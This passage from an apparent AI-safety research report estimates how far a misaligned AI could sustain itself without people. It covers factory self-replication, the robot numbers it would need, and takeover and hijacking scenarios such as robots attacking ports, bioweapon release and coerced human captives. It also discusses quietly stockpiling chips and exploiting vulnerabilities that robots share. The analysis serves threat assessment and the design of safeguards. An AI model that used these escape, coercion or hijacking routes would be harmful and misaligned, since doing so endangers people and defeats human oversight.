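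The robots are a bigger worry. Byrnes notes that students have built fingerless teleoperated robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, but those jobs are not much like rewinding a motor. Chance breakdowns alone probably wouldn't end the project. If two robots each had a 5% chance of breaking down in any month, independently of each other, both would break down in the same month about once in 33 years. A shared weakness would be much more dangerous, because if the same bearing wore out in every robot and none of them could make or find another, having a thousand robots would not help.

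Byrnes's scenario also requires that everyone is already dead, since a single survivor with a hammer could stop the AI's recovery. It therefore gives a lower bound on what an AI could recover from, but is little help in estimating what an AI would need to win a conflict.

### The last few per cent

Engineers who design self-copying factories have worked on the bearing problem for decades. They call the share of its own parts and materials that such a factory can make "closure". A factory with full closure needs only raw materials and energy from outside. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) reports the classic study, conducted in the summer of 1980. It describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, mine and refine the soil, make parts and assemble them into a second factory. It assumes that each copy would take a year.

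The team observed that how hard it is for a machine to copy itself depends on which parts are already supplied. Von Neumann had imagined a machine that picked the parts it needed from a sea of spares and joined them into a copy of itself. In the extreme case, a robot that only had to put a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot could reproduce very easily. Byrnes's robots start in a similar position, because they are surrounded by motors, panels and processors that people have already made.

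Without free parts, every machine that joins the factory brings new requirements. A lathe needs bearings, so the factory must have a machine to grind them, and that machine needs abrasives and a motor. The NASA team noted that this process may or may not come to an end. Suppose a design starts with N kinds of part, and that the machinery for making each kind introduces, on average, r further kinds that the factory could not already make. The complete list then has

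N + Nr + Nr² + … = N / (1 − r)

kinds of part, as long as r is less than 1. If r is 0.5, the list is twice as long as the original design, and if r is 0.9 it is ten times as long. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. The world economy must have a finite list, since it makes all its own machines, but that does not show how much smaller a complete economy could be. The team thought full closure was possible in theory, and admitted that "the minimum size of a self-sufficient 'machine economy' remains unknown".

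They did find that high but partial closure is much easier to reach than full closure. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that 90 to 96 per cent was achievable. The remaining items, known as "vitamin parts", were light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Raw materials followed the same pattern. To obtain all 84 elements found in American industry, a factory would have to process almost 3,000 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of machinery. A simpler design with 18 elements would need 45 kilograms. Either design could reach 90 per cent closure with 14 kilograms or less.

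*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a lunar factory that at first imports the parts it cannot make, then gradually replaces these imports with its own products. The factory starts with about 7.7 tonnes of machinery, including three humanoid robots. This machinery makes a second set that is cruder and 2.5 times as heavy, because the available alloys are poor. Later generations improve, and the share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90 to 95, 99 and finally 100 per cent. The factory makes chips only near the end, because making them requires lithography machines, and the first of those run on chips from Earth.

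In the slower version of the model, 12 tonnes of imports grow into 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoids. In the faster one, 41 tonnes grow into 40,000 tonnes with as many as 100,000 humanoids. If the lunar industry never made its own chips, its imports would have to grow exponentially along with it. At 40,000 tonnes, imported parts making up just 1 per cent of the mass would weigh 400 tonnes, about ten times the 41 tonnes launched in the faster version.

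Metzger and colleagues describe their assessment as very rough, and their lunar factory depends heavily on people on Earth, who steer the early robots, supply the technical knowledge and make the difficult parts. An AI on its own might have the knowledge, but it would have to replace the imported parts with whatever people had left behind. It would also have big advantages over a lunar factory, including air for breathing and combustion, abundant water, and millions of existing workshops.

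Other designers have mostly avoided the chip problem. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) concludes that a space probe could in theory make all of its systems, but proposes bringing the circuitry, power cables and electrical parts of the actuators from Earth. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, would use vacuum tubes instead of chips. He told Space.com, in *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, that making solid-state electronics on the Moon would be "virtually impossible", whereas vacuum tubes need little more than nickel, tungsten, glass and an alloy called Kovar. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues more generally that closure favours simple designs over sophisticated ones.

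Vacuum tubes might control a digger, but they could not run a large AI model. A leading AI processor has tens of billions of transistors. Replacing 80 billion transistors with tubes that each used only a tenth of a watt would require 8 gigawatts, about the output of eight large nuclear reactors. An AI would eventually stop running if it could not make chips, whereas a factory that makes steel beams can treat them as a minor import.

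Byrnes thinks an AI could make chips in a much simpler way than people do. Electron-beam lithography draws a circuit with a beam of electrons instead of projecting it with light. According to Byrnes, it can draw finer details than extreme ultraviolet machines and the equipment is vastly easier to build, but it is so slow that human companies would never use it for mass production. An AI with no competitors could fill square kilometres of warehouse with millions of these machines. It would then not need extreme ultraviolet machines, which are among the hardest equipment to make, but it would have much more to build and maintain. An AI that started with two robots would take a long time to build that many machines. A very small AI might need only a few to replace its worn-out processors, though it would still need purified silicon, chemicals and all the other steps of chipmaking.

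### What the workers do

An industry that could run AI without people would be larger than Byrnes's two robots and smaller than today's workforce of tens of millions. To estimate how many robots it would need, it helps to know how much of the work is physical. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, produced a breakdown in 2026.

The method starts with input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of aluminium smelting, whose entry might list the electricity, ore and machining needed to make aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict America's 1950 steel requirements to within a couple of percentage points.

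Binder takes the 2017 tables, which cover about 400 industries, and adds figures for how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. Binder then replaces the workers with robots and computer chips. A calculation devised by von Neumann gives the mix of industries that would let this economy copy itself fastest. That mix is mostly construction, machinery, metals, electrical equipment and computers. Restaurants, schools and legal services almost disappear because factories don't need them to build more factories.

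Binder next lists the remaining occupations and divides them into tasks using O*NET, an American database of what people do at work. Binder then weights each task by how many people perform it and sorts the tasks by what a machine would need to do them.

| Kind of task | Share of tasks | What could replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary without people, or possible for a remote worker | About 53% | Software |
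| Operating a machine such as a car or crane | 6% | Sensors and controls on the machine |
| Reading instruments, measuring or inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone that carries them |
| Moving about and using the hands | 33% | A robot body |

About half of the manual work is in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit the machines. Another 32 per cent is outdoors or on building sites. Maintenance and repair make up the remaining 18 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all the labour. They are the hardest part to automate because every breakdown is different and the faulty component may be difficult to reach.

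Binder thinks existing kinds of robots could do most of this work if an AI as capable as a person controlled them. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, farm and weld successfully. This is good evidence that not every job needs a human-like hand. It is less convincing for work on a connector hidden behind a panel, and Binder guesses that today's robots could not do a few per cent of tasks, especially work done by feel and routing floppy cables.

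The 33 per cent figure may be too low for estimating how many robots would be needed. The method counts people and tasks rather than hours, so a task that fills most of a worker's day can count the same as one that takes ten minutes. An electrician may have as many kinds of paperwork as kinds of wiring to do, but spend far longer on the wiring. The percentages also describe an economy growing as fast as possible. One that only had to sustain itself would build less and repair more, so a larger share of its work might be of the most difficult kind.

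### A worked example

This report's own calculation combines Cotra's guess with Binder's percentages. If 30 million people sustain an AI population and 33 per cent of their work is manual, that manual work is equivalent to the work of about 10 million full-time manual workers.

A robot needs no sleep or holidays. *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, in which Binder sets out the growth model, compares a worker's 2,000 hours a year with the 8,760 hours in which a robot could in principle be working. One robot could then replace about four people. If W is the number of workers, m the manual share, s the robot's speed compared with a person's and u the fraction of the time it is working, the number of robots is

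R = W × m × (2,000 / 8,760) ÷ (s × u).

R is about 2.3 million if robots work at human speed and never stop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that a robot can work five times as many hours as an employee, which would reduce R to 2 million. But robots have to stop for charging and repairs or to wait for parts, and current humanoids are slow. If robots work at half human speed and run half the time, each does about as much work in a year as one person, and the AI needs about 9 million.

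| Workers replaced | Manual share | Speed | Uptime | Robots needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 33% | Human | 100% | 2.3 million |
| 30 million | 33% | Half | 50% | 9 million |
| 30 million | 60% | Half | 50% | 16 million |
| 10 million | 33% | Half | 50% | 3 million |
| 100 million | 33% | Half | 50% | 30 million |
| 100 million | 60% | Quarter | 50% | 110 million |

The results differ by a factor of almost fifty, although every row uses defensible inputs. They support Cotra's view that an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Reaching Lee's figure of 100 million robots requires several pessimistic assumptions at once, though he was describing the replacement of all human labour, not just the labour that sustains AI. The world already has millions of industrial robots, but most are fixed arms that could not do many of these jobs.

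The formula leaves out the controls an AI would have to add to cranes, lorries and diggers, and the sensors it would need on a vast number of gauges and valves. Maintaining the robots would add more work, since the 2017 tables describe an economy with very few of them. If the fleet spent a fifth of its time repairing itself, it would have to grow from 9 million robots to about 11 million.

The robots would also need computers to control them. *AI industrial takeoff part 1* assumes that matching a human brain takes about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate from 2020. On that assumption, a server with eight graphics processors, running constantly, can do the thinking of about 130 workers. Thinking for all 30 million workers would take roughly 230,000 servers, or 1.8 million processors, drawing a little under 3 gigawatts. That looks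 manageable compared with 9 million robots, but Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand. At the top of that range, the AI would need around 23 million servers and might run short of chips before it ran short of robots.

### Ways to need fewer

An AI could start with fewer robots if it relied on spare parts and left the mines, smelters and chip plants closed. If only a tenth of the 30 million jobs were urgent, it would need about 900,000 robots instead of 9 million, assuming the same half speed and half uptime.

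The AI could put off the rest for as long as its stocks lasted. If it ran 100,000 processors and each lasted six years, it would need about 17,000 replacements a year, so 200,000 in storage would last roughly twelve years. Taking them from abandoned data centres would attract less attention than buying them in advance. The AI would also need bearings, motors and batteries, and batteries lose capacity in storage. It would have to get the factories working again before it ran out of usable supplies of the least durable essential part.

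Running fewer AIs would be a more lasting way to reduce the number of workers needed. Some work, such as looking after servers, grows with the number of AIs, but some is necessary even to supply a single chip. Suppose that 28 million of the 30 million jobs grow in proportion to the AI population, and the other 2 million keep the smallest possible set of mines and factories open. Cutting the population by 99 per cent would then leave about 2.3 million jobs. Replacing the manual part of that work would take about 700,000 robots if they worked at half human speed and ran half the time, or 170,000 if they worked at human speed and never stopped.

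The 2 million figure is invented, because the NASA team could not determine the real one. For an AI willing to keep its population small, it matters more than any other number in the calculation. If the smallest industry that can make chips takes 200,000 people, an AI might replace them with a robot fleet that a single large manufacturer could build. If it takes 10 million, reducing the AI population would save much less.

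A few thousand people could fill the remaining gaps by doing the jobs that robots could not do at all, such as reaching behind a panel to find a loose connector. They would add little to the total amount of labour. If 5,000 people each worked 3,000 hours a year, they would do as much work as about 7,000 robots running at half human speed for half the time, and the fleet would have millions of robots.

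But there could be many of those jobs. If the last 1 per cent of the work needed people, as Lee expects, an AI with Cotra's figure of 30 million jobs to fill would need 300,000 people. Binder points out that an economy in which people still did one task in twenty could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, but one in twenty of those 30 million jobs would still require 1.5 million people. An AI could manage with 3,000 people only if machines did 99.99 per cent of the work.

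A small AI could reach this point more easily, because if it needed only 2.3 million jobs done, 4,600 people could do the last 0.2 per cent. Lee's main objection would still apply, since people in Taiwan would be of little use if the fault was in Chile. An AI that needed only a little of everything could avoid this problem by running its plants in turn. The same crew might spend a month at a copper mine producing several years' supply, then move on to the smelter. Some plants, possibly including chip factories, are hard to stop and restart, but an AI with large stocks would at least not need people at every site every day.

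The coercion that Cotra warns about would therefore be most useful once industry was almost fully automated. A few thousand captives could not replace tens of millions of workers, but they might be enough to do the remaining jobs that robots couldn't.

### Keeping count

The threshold is so uncertain partly because nobody has measured how many people and machines AI depends on now. Cotra's proposed map of the AI supply chain would help by counting the workers, machines and power plants that support an AI population of millions. She wants to know "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?" and would then track how the number of people AI needs changes over time.

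Collier pointed out during Cotra and Lee's debate that it is hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. The person who services a lorry that carries chemicals to a chip plant is part of the system, and so, less directly, is whoever grows that person's food. Two careful researchers could draw the boundary in different places and get totals that differed by tens of millions. They might still agree about the trend if each kept the same boundary from year to year.

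The answer also depends on how long the people are gone. Existing AIs would keep running for years if every chip worker vanished, but many might stop within days if every power-station operator did. Separate counts for a week, a year and a decade would therefore be more useful than a single one. The one-week count would show how much immediate leverage people had over an AI that was already hostile, while the ten-year count would come closer to showing whether it could do without them permanently.

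Companies could test how much a plant depends on workers by keeping everyone out for a week, with a crew standing by, and recording what went wrong. This would be a better measure than payroll figures, because a plant may employ people it could do without, or depend on a contractor who visits twice a year. Companies could repeat the test as they automated.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which considers machine industries in space, argues that dependence on people comes in degrees, is not permanent, and can decline as closure rises. The decline could be uneven. A factory could go from 90 to 99 per cent closure and still be unable to run without the same imported chip, so the number of people it needed might barely change for years and then fall sharply once it could make that chip itself.

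People could also deliberately leave such a gap open. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) argues that self-copying machines are safer if they depend on some inputs they cannot make, much as living things depend on particular nutrients. For an AI economy, that might mean making one essential component only in plants that people alone could run. The component would have to be hard to stockpile, since an AI with a twenty-year supply could use that time to learn how to make it.

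## How many robots exist and what harm they could do

An AI that had stockpiled every component it could not make would still need machines to install them. The calculation based on Cotra's and Binder's figures gave totals from 170,000 robots, for an AI that kept its population small, to 110 million. A middle case, which assumed each robot did about as much work in a year as a person, came to 9 million. Factories already have five million industrial robots, but very few of them could do the jobs in that calculation. Anyone who wanted to hurt people with hijacked robots would also mostly look for other kinds.

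### Five million arms

The total comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body that has compiled robot statistics for three decades. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, the number in use grew by 9 per cent in 2025 and has more than doubled in seven years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025. The IFR forecasts that installations will grow by about 7 per cent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

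According to Müller (2025) in *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR estimates the operational stock, meaning the number of robots in use, for every country except Japan by adding up the last twelve years of installations. This assumes that each robot works for exactly twelve years. A study of major manufacturers in 2000 suggested that 15 years might be more accurate, but Müller expects the cheap robots that have recently become popular to last less than five. If cheap models take over the market, the real stock could be much smaller than the official estimate, because five years of installations at the 2025 rate would total only about three million robots.

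The count leaves out a lot of other automation, including machines that place components on circuit boards, dedicated loaders for machine tools, and automated storage systems. It also leaves out arms that a person operates remotely, but it includes robots that carry wafers around chip plants. If a company mounts an arm on a wheeled platform, the IFR records the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot.

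An AI that broke into the controller of a typical industrial robot would control a strong arm fixed in one place. It could injure anyone within reach and ruin whatever the robot was making, but it could not send the robot to mend a transformer. By Müller's definitions, the robot follows a task program, which is a set of instructions for one particular job. The AI could rewrite the program, because the IFR counts only robots whose movements can be changed without altering the machine. But a different job may require physical changes too. The IFR does not count the tool at the end of the arm as part of the robot, and a robot with a welding gun cannot pick up a spanner until the tool is changed.

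The arms are also already in use. The 9 million robots in the earlier calculation would replace people who still have jobs in an economy that uses these arms, so subtracting five million from nine million would be a mistake. An AI with no use for cars could move the arms from car plants to other work, but it would first need something mobile with hands to unbolt them.

### Counting humanoids

Humanoid robots are closer to what the calculation assumes, but there are far fewer of them. The IFR counted them for the first time in 2026. Reuters reports in *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) that the 7,000 sold in 2025 were for industrial and professional use, and that many did no productive work. Research institutions had bought some, and companies were using others to generate training data for AI. Carmakers were among the first to adopt humanoids, but they were trying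 out only a few, or at most a few dozen, in each programme.

Fortune (2026) cites a much higher figure for the same year, more than 13,000, from the research firm Omdia. Different definitions probably explain part of the difference. The IFR's announcement, in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), describes the 7,000 as full-size robots more than 140 centimetres tall. That definition would exclude the G1, the best-selling humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, which is about 130 centimetres tall.

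Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ even more. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese manufacturers. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, cites nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. The highest figure, more than 40,000 for China, comes from another Chinese industry body and is reported in Tao and Zhang (2026), *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*.

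The highest figure, 40,000, is hard to reconcile with what individual companies shipped. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, shipped 9,700 humanoids in those six months, and Counterpoint Research puts Unitree's total at just over 7,000. Galbot, the third-largest, shipped about 1,100. The rest of the Chinese industry would have had to ship about 22,000, or twenty times Galbot's total. The industry body may have included small or simple machines that the research firms left out.

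DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports Counterpoint's latest count of more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Adding Omdia's figure for 2025 gives about 50,000 since the start of 2025. As a rough check, Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoids in total by September. If AgiBot had always held the 43 per cent market share that Counterpoint found for early 2026, the whole industry would have made about 46,000.

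杨 (2026) reports in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* that more than 60 per cent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research, education and data collection. About 19 per cent went to guiding visitors and serving shoppers, 13 per cent to manufacturing, and 5 per cent to warehousing and logistics. Of Counterpoint's total of 22,000 robots, only about 4,000 therefore went to factories and warehouses. The IFR adds that most uses are still specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely.

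That dependence on human operators shows that the software cannot yet do the work alone, so a hijacker would not gain a robot that could work unaided. But it also means that many humanoids already have a channel through which someone elsewhere can move their arms, and a sufficiently skilled AI could use it too.

### Everything else that moves

Wheeled robots are much more common in warehouses than humanoids. The 238 suppliers in the IFR's sample sold 117,500 professional robots for transport and logistics in 2025, up 21 per cent. That figure leaves out suppliers outside the sample and robots sold in earlier years that are still in use. Amazon, which builds many of its own robots, announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth. These machines mostly carry shelves, bins or parcels over flat floors, and they cannot climb stairs.

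Driverless taxis are still few by comparison. The licence Brooks mentions allows Waymo about 4,000 in San Francisco. Each taxi weighs about two tonnes and travels at normal traffic speeds, so a few hundred could do more damage than a far larger number of warehouse robots.

Drones are harder to count because so many people and armies buy, lose and crash them. The US Federal Aviation Administration had roughly 800,000 on its register in late 2024, but hobbyists do not have to register the lightest ones. Military production has grown even faster than civilian ownership. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October 2024 that Ukraine could make four million drones a year. It is hard to estimate from that figure how many exist at any moment, because a large share explode on their first flight.

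| Machine | Number | Mobility | Dexterity | Remote connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million in use at the end of 2025 | Usually none | Good at one task with one tool | Usually through the factory's own network |
| Surgical robots | 8,400 sold in 2025 | None while working | Very high, with a surgeon in control | Usually a console in the same room |
| Humanoids | About 50,000 sold from January 2025 to September 2026 | Walk or roll, mostly indoors | Limited | Common, often for teleoperation |
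| Transport and logistics robots | 117,500 sold in 2025 | Good on smooth floors | None, unless someone adds an arm | Software that directs the whole fleet |
| Driverless taxis | Waymo's San Francisco licence covers about 4,000 | High on roads | None | Constant, with people available to advise |
| Civilian drones | Roughly 800,000 on the US register in 2024 | High, but for short flights | Very little | Radio link to a pilot |
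| Military drones | Ukraine could make 4 million a year in 2024 | High, though many fly only once | None | Radio or cable; some steer themselves |
| Household robots | 34.2 million sold in 2025 | One floor of one home | Almost none | Often through the home's internet connection |

Humanoids are the only robots in the table meant to both move around and use tools, and they are among the rarest. The most numerous robots cannot use tools, and those with the most dexterity are fixed in place.

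### Robots as insiders

A robot's location may matter more to an attacker than its dexterity. Vermeer and colleagues use the term "insider threat", which security staff normally apply to an employee who misuses a key or a password. A robot in a home, port or refinery is an insider in the same sense, because its owner has already let it inside. A hijacked robot also avoids a risk posed by the human accomplices whom Karnofsky's AIs would recruit, who might lose their nerve or call the police.

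How serious the threat is depends on who controls the robots. An individual might use one robot to stalk or assault somebody at little personal risk. A criminal or terrorist group could organise a series of attacks. Vermeer and colleagues say the largest attacks could come only from states, groups with similar abilities, or a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

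Their main example is an attack on the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area. Other driverless vehicles block the motorways so emergency services cannot get through, and autonomous locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work close enough to be at risk from the blasts, fires and chemicals. The country also loses a significant part of its oil refining and the use of ports that handle a third of its container shipping.

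The paper adds that even after the fires were out, people would not trust robots until engineers had found out what went wrong. In the meantime, somebody would have to repair the ports. If robots had taken over most repair work by then, there might be too few trained people to do it. The same explosion could therefore do more harm to a society that had automated its maintenance than to one that had not.

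Vermeer and colleagues do not estimate how likely such an attack is or how many machines it would take. Parts of it are still a long way off. American freight trains have human crews, and hijacking a delivery robot does not provide explosives, so the attacker would still need suppliers and people or machines to load the vehicles. Blocked roads are much more plausible. Waymo's cars obstructed junctions across San Francisco during the power cut of December 2025, although nobody had hijacked them.

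### Mobility, hands and a computer on board

Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous manipulation and enough onboard computing to run an AGI. Each capability makes the other two more dangerous. A mobile robot without hands can carry something to a target but cannot open the door or operate the equipment inside. A robot that has hands but cannot move around is dangerous only within its reach.

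A robot's onboard computer affects how people could fight back. If the robot relies on AI running in a data centre, its owner can stop the robot by cutting the connection, and the authorities can stop a whole fleet by shutting down the servers. A robot that runs its AI onboard could continue after losing contact, at least until its battery ran out, so an intruder who got in through a remote connection would be harder to remove.

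Few existing robots have all three. But the authors want governments to act early, while manufacturers can still change their designs cheaply. They argue that once millions of capable robots are in use, a single software update might turn them into weapons.

### Weaknesses in common

Whether one update or one break-in could reach so many robots depends on how much the robots have in common. Security researchers have been finding shared weaknesses for years. In 2017 Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of the security firm IOActive reported nearly 50 flaws in home, business and industrial robots from six manufacturers. Most were familiar from other connected devices, such as poorly protected communications and inadequate checks on who was giving orders. Some came from software components that many robot makers use.

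In a more recent case, in September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a security weakness in several of Unitree's four-legged and humanoid robots, which people now buy in large numbers. A compromised robot could have compromised others nearby, so an attacker would not have had to reach each one separately. Unitree soon said it had completed most of the fixes.

This kind of flaw is especially serious in humanoids because AgiBot and Unitree sell about three-quarters of them, so a weakness in these two companies' products could affect most of the world's stock. Even without an attacker, if an unusual situation causes one robot to make a dangerous mistake, all the others that run the same AI model may make it too.

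Industrial arms are more varied because the big manufacturers use different controllers and programming languages. Careful factories also keep their machines off the public internet. An attacker would have to break into many factories separately, although a capable AI could work on many at once.

Hacking a robot is also easier than using it well. Someone who finds a security flaw may be able to watch through the camera or switch off the motors, but making the robot pick up an unfamiliar object requires software that can control that particular body. Until recently, the lack of such software protected people almost as much as passwords did. That protection will weaken as robots become more useful, because a hijacker could also use the skills that let a humanoid stack shelves for its owner.

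### Limits on what robots can do

Vermeer and colleagues propose three layers of protection. Manufacturers should first design robots to fail safely, then secure them against tampering and intrusion. Laws should address the remaining risks, partly by banning some combinations of abilities.

Their general rule is that a robot should have only the abilities its job requires. A vacuum cleaner does not need arms, and a robot that helps old people out of bed does not need a grip strong enough to break bones. The paper also suggests the following limits:

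- Robot controllers would use narrow AI for navigation and for the task in hand, with no AGI.
- Mobile robots would ignore wireless signals from anyone except authorised controllers.
- Owners could install software updates only while the robot was stationary and plugged into an approved charging station.
- Robots would obey signals that kept them away from places such as refineries, and would have a safe way to shut down.

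Simply stopping is not always a safe way to shut down, since a drone that stops in flight will fall on whatever is underneath. The proposed order of priority is to avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, and then to go somewhere safe to wait for repair.

Each limit has drawbacks. A robot that cannot run an advanced AI itself or receive instructions from one elsewhere will be safer, but it will not be the general-purpose worker that companies hope to sell. Vermeer and colleagues accept that almost any broad restriction would harm economic competitiveness, and that a manufacturer might comply with the wording of a ban while evading its purpose. Inspectors would also struggle to examine millions of machines. Vermeer and colleagues therefore prefer security rules to bans for most robots in most places, but they would forbid the sale of armed, generally capable robots to civilians.

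These measures would work better against outsiders than against an AI that the manufacturer used to write the updates. Wired updates would slow down an outsider who wanted to hijack a fleet, but they would not stop the manufacturer's AI, because its code would arrive through the approved charger with a valid signature. The paper partly addresses this by requiring direct human authorisation and supervision before an AGI can create a robot's controller. The supervisor would then have to notice a hidden instruction in a very large program or, harder still, in the weights of a neural network. If people build the robot economy themselves and put AI in charge of it, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues imagine, the most dangerous AI might control the robots without having to hack them.

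### Hijacking first and rebuilding afterwards

A hijacked fleet of robots plays a larger part in a short scenario in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper mainly about how states could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence. In the scenario, somebody releases a capable AI without safeguards after technology companies have sold agile humanoid robots to warehouses, factories and households. The AI hacks the robots, makes several biological weapons and uses the robots to spread them. This leaves humanity unable to respond, and the AI can then take as long as it likes to rebuild infrastructure under its own control.

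The scenario combines two very different jobs. Spreading a disease might take a small number of robots a few days. The scenario does not explain how the AI makes the pathogens, which would require a laboratory as well as manual labour. Some people would probably survive, as in the disease scenarios Vermeer's team studied, but an AI that only wanted to prevent organised resistance would not have to find them all.

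The rebuilding would take far longer, and waiting would help less than the passage implies, because the robots would wear out even if the AI could wait for a century. Suppose that hijacked humanoids could not make spare parts, and that half the fleet failed every week even after they had stripped broken robots for components. All 50,000 of today's humanoids would be gone in about four months, and a fleet ten times as large would last only three or four weeks longer. But if the robots could repair one another indefinitely, the AI might manage with the very small fleet that Byrnes describes. The ability to make parts matters much more here than the number of robots the AI seizes.

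Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably call the scenario a simplified baseline, and say that other plans could work faster and depend less on robots. An AI could recruit people to help with the attack, so the lack of a large humanoid fleet would not rule out the first half of the scenario, but the second half needs machines that nobody has built yet.

### Enough for harm, too few for upkeep

Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airbases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, gives some idea of how few machines can cause serious damage. Ukraine used 117 drones, which American officials estimated hit up to 20 military aircraft and destroyed about ten. People had spent a year and a half preparing the operation and had smuggled the drones into Russia, so it was far from autonomous. An attacker in the port scenario would avoid much of that work because the robots would already be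 there.

The port attack might take hundreds or thousands of machines, because they would have to reach hundreds of tanks and block several roads. The world has far more mobile robots and drones than that. The machines would not have to last, because a drone can do its damage in one flight, and it would help the victims little if the authorities regained control of the fleet the next morning. Taking over enough machines at once, getting explosives or a pathogen, and avoiding discovery beforehand are now bigger obstacles to mass harm than the number of machines that exist.

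Takeover would be harder, because the AI would have to keep control after people realised what was happening. People could switch off charging stations, cut communications and smash the robots. Most battery-powered robots would stop within hours or days unless the AI also controlled their electricity supply and had people or other robots to maintain them.

Running an economy requires robots that can do thousands of different jobs every day for years. The 50,000 humanoids sold since the start of 2025 are about 0.6 per cent of the 9 million in the earlier calculation. The smallest fleet that calculation produced was 170,000, and today's humanoids would make up less than a third of it. Even that comparison overstates what they could do, because it assumes robots that work at human speed without ever stopping, and most existing humanoids were sold to perform, teach or collect data.

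Today's stock of robots is therefore large enough to do serious harm but far too small for upkeep. The capacity for harm and the capacity for upkeep could also grow at different rates. Another ten million drones would give an attacker many more weapons but would not help an AI with repairs such as replacing worn bearings. A few hundred thousand durable robots with good hands could do much more to reduce an AI's dependence on people, even though they would hardly change the world total.

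## How close factories, chip plants and power grids are to running without people

An AI would need fewer robots if the plants it depends on already ran without people. Some nearly do on an ordinary day. Software controls the process, machines move the materials, and a few people watch screens. Most of the other staff install, clean and repair equipment, and companies have automated much less of that work.

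An AI that could do any remote job could immediately take over the work people do on screens, but it could not physically replace a pump. How close each part of the chain is to running without people therefore depends mainly on how much of its maintenance still needs them.

### From the mine to the robot factory

The staff numbers below are the companies' own, except for the line workers, whom the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts.

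| Link | What machines already do | What people still do | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Drill, drive lorries and trains | Change tyres, replace worn crusher parts | About 600 at Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri iron-ore mine in Australia |
| Chip fabrication | Carry and process the wafers | Service machines, trace faults, install equipment | About 6,000 planned for TSMC's first three fabs in Arizona |
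| Data centres | Run the servers and move work off failed ones | Replace parts, look after power and cooling | About 500 planned for Microsoft's first data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin |
| Electricity | Balance supply and demand, switch circuits | Repair lines, overhaul generators | About 120,000 line workers in the United States |
| Robot assembly | Machine the parts and do much of the assembly | Bring materials, maintain the machines | About 10,000 at FANUC, across all its businesses |

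Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri iron-ore mine is about as automated as any mine, but it still needs hundreds of people. The company designed it around driverless lorries and drills, staff in Perth supervise them from some 1,500 kilometres away, and a robotic laboratory tests the ore. An open-pit iron-ore mine is also easy to automate, because the roads are wide and the lorries repeat the same trips.

In a modern chip plant, people hardly touch the product. Wafers travel between machines in sealed pods that hang from overhead tracks, and software routes each pod. Lee supposed in his debate with Cotra that the remaining workers were there to fix machines, and the companies' figures suggest that this work takes many people. TSMC's plans work out to about 2,000 people per fab. Texas Instruments, which makes simpler chips, expects to employ about 3,000 at four fabs in Sherman, Texas.

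Those totals leave out the suppliers' engineers. ASML earned €6.5 billion of its €28.3 billion sales in 2024, or 23 per cent, from servicing and upgrading machines customers already had. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for depositing and etching layers, earned the same share from its services division in the 2024 financial year ($6.2 billion of $27.2 billion). Installation takes even more labour. ASML's newest lithography machine arrives in 250 crates, and 250 engineers need about six months to assemble it.

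Robots have begun to do a little of the servicing. In December 2024 the equipment maker Lam Research announced Dextro, a robotic arm on a cart that fits replacement parts, tightens bolts and cleans away residue in some of Lam's etching machines. Lam said Dextro eliminated the 5 per cent error rate common when people tighten the bolts by hand. But a technician has to bring it to the machine and supervise it, and it works only on certain Lam models. A fab has hundreds of machines from many manufacturers, so automating its maintenance this way would take many separate projects.

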